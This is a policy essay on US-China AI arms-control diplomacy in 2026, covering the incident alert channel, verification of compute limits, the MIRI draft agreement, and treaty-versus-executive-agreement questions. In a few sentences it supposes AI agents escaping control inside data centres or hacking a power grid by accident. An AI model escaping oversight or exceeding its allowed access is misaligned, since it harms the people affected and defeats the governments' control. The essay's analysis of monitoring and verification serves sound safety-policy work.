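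On 20 September 2026, a few days before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. The proposal did not touch American controls on chip exports, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). During the visit, the two presidents agreed to set up a channel for communicating about such incidents. They also agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, according to *Urgent* (Xinhua, 2026). The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

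These announcements did not limit AI development, so inspectors had nothing to check. The incident channel does have a small verification problem, because a foreign government may not detect an AI agent that gets out of control inside a company's data centre. By contrast, under the 1988 agreement on missile launches, each country can use its satellites to detect a launch that the other failed to announce.

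The channel also needs definitions. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Stephen Wu, an investor, asking whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or a market crash. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on when an incident is serious enough to tell the other side. He thought the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. This concern is a mild version of the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

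Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The first limit would cover software that chooses supply routes, but the second might not cover a single drone strike. Neither government included the understanding in a written statement after the talks (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*) or has explained how it would work in practice (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). It would be hard to verify in any case, because an inspector who examined a drone could not tell whether an officer would approve its strikes in a war.

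It is unconfirmed whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Bessent said on 10 November that preparations had begun, and the Taiwanese news site United Daily News gave the round's date as 27 November. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri wrote in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the round was still due that month. He suggested that the talks turn next to what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent had similarly expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. The presidents may meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

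Neither government has asked the other to slow down. After Shenzhen, Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted to regulate AI for safety and would work on sensible rules, according to 聯合新聞網's *川普稱與習近平對AI監管有共識 將合作制定安全規範*. But he has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, but that call is compatible with developing AI as fast as possible.

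Beijing has voiced suspicion of proposals for a slowdown, and with reason, since a freeze at today's level would preserve the American lead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. Beijing could easily see a compute threshold as another export control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the presidents promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough.

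Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described an AI pacing deal as "like a one-page document". One page is enough to state a limit, and the Moscow Treaty of 2002 was not much longer, but that treaty relied on START I's long inspection protocol. A one-page AI deal would have to do without detailed verification terms or leave them for later.

### Build the tools first

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, founders of the AI security company Gladstone AI, interviewed arms-control negotiators for their post *Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty*. The brothers favor building the verification tools before trying to negotiate a deal.

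The case for developing verification first is strong but incomplete. Most technical methods for checking a data centre are not ready, and a government can develop them without its rival's consent. If political relations then improve suddenly, as they did under Gorbachev, negotiators could offer checks that engineers have already tested. Even without a deal, the tools would have other uses, for example in finding smuggled chips.

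This approach has two precedents, both from nuclear testing. After the 1958 Conference of Experts, the two sides argued over whether its numbers were settled, but the later Group of Scientific Experts could drop designs that failed.

AI researchers could learn from this by keeping their results provisional. A joint American and Chinese team might report that a network tap caught 85% of disguised training runs in a trial, with a 5% false-alarm rate. The team should probably not recommend a number of inspections, because the governments would start treating that number as agreed.

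The main objection is that technical work takes time. The Group of Scientific Experts worked for nearly twenty years before negotiators agreed on a text. If the computing power used to train frontier models keeps doubling every six months, then after two years of technical work governments would be trying to limit training runs sixteen times as large as today's. By then, AI systems might be doing much of the AI research that the limit was supposed to slow.

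Another problem is that nobody has said when the verification tools would be good enough. Seismologists could tell most explosions from earthquakes by the end of the 1960s, but no comprehensive nuclear test ban followed for more than 25 years. A government that dislikes a limit can keep delaying it by asking for better tools. One remedy is for each government to state in advance what performance it would accept, such as a 90% chance of finding a hidden site with 20,000 advanced chips within three months. It could still change its mind, but it would have to explain why.

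### A rough deal now and a durable one later

Supporters of a quick interim deal expect the politics to move much faster than the research. They imagine a president suddenly alarmed that AI companies are about to lose control of their systems. The president would have days or weeks to act, which is too little time to negotiate something like the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Kennedy faced a similar deadline during the Cuban missile crisis, when he worked with about fifteen advisers for thirteen days.

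Under this proposal, the United States and China would first agree on a crude limit to gain time. They would check compliance using what they already have, such as spies, satellites, export records and inspectors who can count chips. Meanwhile, they would develop better verification for a lasting agreement.

The proposal also changes which research is urgent. By one estimate, fewer than a hundred people work full-time on verifying frontier AI, and a crisis might multiply that number by a hundred or more. Supporters would therefore leave cryptographic proofs and specially designed chips for later. Governments would also be unlikely to trust a new device in the first week. Before a crisis, researchers would work on inspection procedures, records of where chips have gone, and satellite monitoring.

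How much could a country get away with under such a deal? Suppose the deal lasts six months and bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten think other countries could not rule out a concealed site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, such a site could perform:

- with 10,000 chips, about 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in six months, which is below the limit
- with 100,000 chips, about 6.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or six times the limit

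Existing intelligence could therefore miss a fairly serious violation, though probably not an enormous one. A shorter deal would reduce the risk, since the same site could do only half as much in three months.

The American lead could make this risk acceptable to Washington. One guess is that China is about six months behind but would need 10 to 14 months to reach the level where American developers stopped, because it could no longer learn from newer American models. If so, the United States could sign a six-month deal and still be ahead at the end, even if China cheated from the first day and nobody noticed.

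China would not have the same protection. If American companies cheated for six months, the gap would grow, and China would have lost time it could have spent catching up. Weak checks could therefore satisfy Washington but not Beijing. A deal might need to give China better access than the United States gets, or something else of value, such as more chips.

The 2013 interim plan with Iran is the encouraging precedent, but inspectors were already working in Iran at the time. No inspectorate exists for AI chips, and nobody has a complete list of where the chips are. In this respect, an AI deal would start out more like the Iranian memorandum of June 2026.

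A rough deal would be much safer if it began with a baseline. Each country could declare its large data centres within, say, two weeks and let inspectors count the chips at a sample of them. This needs no new technology, but the host would have to let foreigners in, which neither country has offered to do.

The interim limit could also last longer than anyone intended, as the 2013 freeze did. Delay would matter more for AI if Gan is right that a pause becomes harder to monitor as countries install more chips. Gaps in the limit could cause problems even sooner, as with the warheads that SALT I left out.

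### Limits and verification in one text

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that works on the dangers of superintelligent AI, has drafted an agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. The draft settles the limit and the verification together, and sets two thresholds, at 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The last column of the table uses the same assumptions about chip speed and utilisation as before.

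| Size of training run (FLOP) | Rule | H100s needed to do it in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² | Allowed | 3 or fewer |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed if monitored | About 3 to 320 |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | More than about 320 |

Satellites could not find three chips, or even 320, so the draft relies on tracking the chips and checking how their owners use them. Without an agreement on tracking, the lower threshold would have very little effect, and the upper one would restrain only countries that wanted to comply. This is a good reason to negotiate the thresholds and the checks in one text.

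The draft also restricts research that advances towards superintelligence and research that would make the agreement harder to verify. The second kind might include a method for training one large model on thousands of chips in scattered buildings, which need not be dangerous in itself but would help a government hide a training run. Part of the research limit therefore exists only to aid verification, and negotiators could hardly write that part before they knew how the checks would work.

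The closest precedent is the INF Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the ban, the lists of missiles and the inspection rules at the same time. An AI agreement would also need lists of chips and data centres on the day it is signed. The INF negotiators had an easier task, since they were banning a few types of missile built in known factories. AI chips also run shopping websites and hospital software, and their owners would keep using them for this.

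MIRI thinks its draft agreement would be technically sufficient if governments put it into practice today, though advances in AI could weaken it. This is more optimistic than the Oxford report's five-year estimate, probably because the draft gives inspectors wide powers over chips.

The paper also acknowledges that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist, which is a more serious problem than any technical one. The agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is a tenth of the threshold for the EU's extra duties, so it would stop frontier training altogether. Governments that wanted only a slower pace could keep the same structure and raise both thresholds. A secret site would have to be larger to break a ban above 10²⁶ FLOP, so other countries would be more likely to find it.

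A complete text also takes time to negotiate. The INF Treaty took nine months from the first full American draft, even though the Soviet leader badly wanted an agreement. If frontier AI kept developing at its current pace during such a negotiation, the draft thresholds could be out of date before anyone signed. Negotiators could reduce this problem by agreeing to a freeze for the duration of the talks, but they would need some of the rough checks that the interim proposal relies on.

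### Domestic steps first

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps. AI companies would first let outside evaluators work inside them and then coordinate on the pace of development, and governments would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Altman said OpenAI would match it.

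The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, also gives domestic action a large role in its plan for pacing frontier AI development in the United States (Lifland et al.). The US government can audit its own companies without a rival's consent, so it can act before solving the hardest verification problem.

Early domestic checks might also make international ones easier. Triolo's point about the incident channel applies here, because a government that does not know what its own companies are doing cannot give reliable information to anyone else. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that both countries lack the necessary institutions. Several Chinese ministries and agencies have an interest in AI risk, but none is clearly in charge of evaluating frontier models. The American evaluation process, which began with an executive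 order in June 2026, is voluntary and concentrates on cyber risks. Asia Society expects cooperation to take at least one or two years to develop and to consist of several layers instead of a single treaty.

The trial inspections that governments ran at their own chemical plants from 1988 are a useful precedent. Evaluators inside an AI company could run similar trials to find out, for instance, how much of a training log an inspector has to read to confirm that a run stayed below a threshold. The company could then point out which entries would reveal its methods to a competitor.

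However, the chemical trials did not require anyone to give up chemical weapons first. A domestic slowdown would require a real sacrifice, and Catalini's objection that China would have no reason to wait applies directly to it. Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons helped produce a treaty, but few people in Washington think the country could give up frontier AI as easily. Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that American laboratories had to keep their lead.

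Another risk is that the other side suddenly stops cooperating, as the Soviet Union did when it ended the voluntary pause in nuclear testing in 1961. The United States could limit the damage by slowing down for a fixed period, perhaps six months. It would extend the slowdown only if China also slowed down and allowed verification. That condition would turn a domestic slowdown into an offer to China, and the two governments would soon be negotiating over verification.

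Amodei's second step also poses a legal problem, because competitors that agree to hold back a product can breach antitrust law. American companies would probably want the government's approval before coordinating. Placing outside evaluators within a single company doesn't raise this problem, which may be one reason companies could promise that step so quickly.

### Talks without commitments, or no agreement

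Others would go no further than the two governments already have. The R Street Institute opposes signing formal limits but supports continuing talks and voluntary norms, because these do not oblige either country to hold back while the other goes ahead. It is wary of letting the Treasury Department lead the talks, since finance officials might produce binding commitments and "verifiable metrics" that look like achievements at a summit. Treasury Secretary Bessent has led the talks.

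The institute's model is the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The hotline helped the two governments communicate in a crisis, and its value did not depend on any treaty. An AI channel could also be useful without a treaty. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid by accident, a quick explanation might persuade Beijing that it was not under attack.

Before the September meeting, the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, was more hopeful about dialogue. It did not expect a treaty, but it wanted both governments to discuss openly the risk of losing control of advanced models. The governments could then learn whether they fear the same thing, which they would need to know before choosing a limit.

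Dodge and Hochberg (2026), writing for NIPP, reject arms control for AI because they expect China to cheat. They argue that American companies would mostly obey a treaty because courts would enforce it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure its own side did not. They compare this with Germany under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. They also think China favours AI arms control because it knows it is behind in several critical areas.

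The German example supports them. Allied inspectors worked in Germany until 1927, and the German army still evaded the limits, partly by training pilots in the Soviet Union. The Soviet example is less clear. The Soviet Union broke the biological weapons ban, which had no inspections, but it destroyed its intermediate-range missiles under the INF Treaty while American officers watched. If China is less likely to comply than the United States, the United States has good reason to demand strict terms and to refuse a deal that lacks them, but some deals might still be better than none.

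Dodge and Hochberg's account of Chinese motives also does not fit well with Beijing's distrust of a slowdown. China may want international rules on how countries use AI but still object to a limit on how fast it can catch up. Its negotiators could clarify China's position only by responding to an actual proposal.

The main objection to both positions is that talks do not slow AI development. A hotline would let Trump and Xi discuss a dangerous AI system after it had escaped, but competition would still push companies to build such systems. Supporters of talks could answer that nothing more is possible now. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship could support. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

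A government that refused an agreement and chose to race would still need to monitor how many chips its rival had and what the rival was using them for, but it would have no right to inspect them.

### Treaty or executive agreement

The legal form of a deal affects how much American negotiators could leave unsettled. Under the US Constitution, a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators who vote. The president can also make an executive agreement, either alone or with the approval of simple majorities in both houses of Congress. Treaties and executive agreements can both bind the United States under international law. A political commitment, such as the 2015 Iran deal, creates no legal obligation.

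The Senate's timetable has varied enormously:

| Treaty | Time from signature to Senate vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban, 1963 | Seven weeks | Approved |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Under six months | Approved |
| New START, 2010 | Eight months | Approved |
| Comprehensive test ban, 1996 | Three years | Rejected |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Over four years | Approved |
| Threshold Test Ban, 1974 | Sixteen years | Approved |

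Even if the Senate considered the text for only eight months, the computing power used to train frontier models would grow by a factor of about two and a half at the current rate. An executive agreement could take effect much sooner, which would suit a rough interim deal.

But a 1961 arms control law bars the president from committing the country to militarily significant limits on its forces or weapons unless the Senate approves a treaty or Congress passes legislation. It is unclear whether a private company's training run would count as a weapon. A limit that also covered the Pentagon's models would be more likely to fall under the law. In 1972 Nixon sent the ABM Treaty to the Senate but asked both houses to approve the SALT I Interim Agreement by ordinary resolution, and they did.

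Inspections would make it harder to avoid Congress, because the data centres belong to private companies and the president would probably need new legislation to make them admit Chinese inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention was a full treaty, and Congress still had to pass a law to carry it out. That law lets inspectors into a private plant only with the owner's consent or a warrant. If American negotiators promised access before they had the legal power to provide it, China might not discover the problem until its inspectors arrived.

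Senate scrutiny may be a better reason than durability to choose a treaty over an executive agreement. The Senate's scrutiny of the INF Treaty led officials to settle disputed inspection points before it took effect. A hurried executive agreement would not get that kind of examination unless the administration arranged it. Treaties are often expected to last longer, and Trump did leave the Iran deal easily, but he also withdrew from the INF Treaty.

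A freeze of a few months, checked mainly by satellites and perhaps a few voluntary visits, could be an executive agreement or a political commitment. An agreement that opened American data centres to regular foreign inspection would probably need some form of congressional approval. A treaty requires Senate votes from both parties, so the administration would be wise to show senators the verification terms while it could still change them.

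### What each order requires before signature

The five proposals postpone different decisions, so they also need different things to be ready when the parties sign.

| Order | Settle before signature | Leave until later |
|---|---|---|
| Tools first | Tested methods, the performance each side will accept, then the limit and full terms | Minor procedures |
| Rough interim deal | A simple limit, an end date, declared data centres, first inspection visits | Detailed terms, better methods, the lasting limit |
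| One text | Thresholds, chip tracking, access to sites, who judges compliance, how to revise the limit | Equipment lists, inspectors' training |
| Domestic steps first | Nothing with China at the start; later, a limit and access for the other country's inspectors | Most international terms, until domestic checks have worked |
| Talks without commitments | Who answers the hotline, what counts as an incident | Any limit and all inspection terms |

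Washington could take domestic steps, such as setting up audits or even slowing its own companies, without asking China for anything, but the audit reports would be written for American regulators. They might contain trade secrets or depend on promises of confidentiality to the companies. If the two governments later wanted to share the results, they would have to renegotiate those promises with the companies before agreeing on terms with each other. It would be easier to write the first audit contracts to allow for sharing results with a foreign government.

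The end date of the rough interim deal matters almost as much as its limit. A deal that expires makes it easy for a country to resume development, while one that renews automatically could leave both countries relying on weak checks for years. The negotiators could allow renewal only if inspectors had completed certain visits before the end date. For example, a six-month freeze might continue for another six months if each side had opened its ten largest declared data centres to inspectors. The two governments would not have to agree at the start on everything the inspectors would eventually see.
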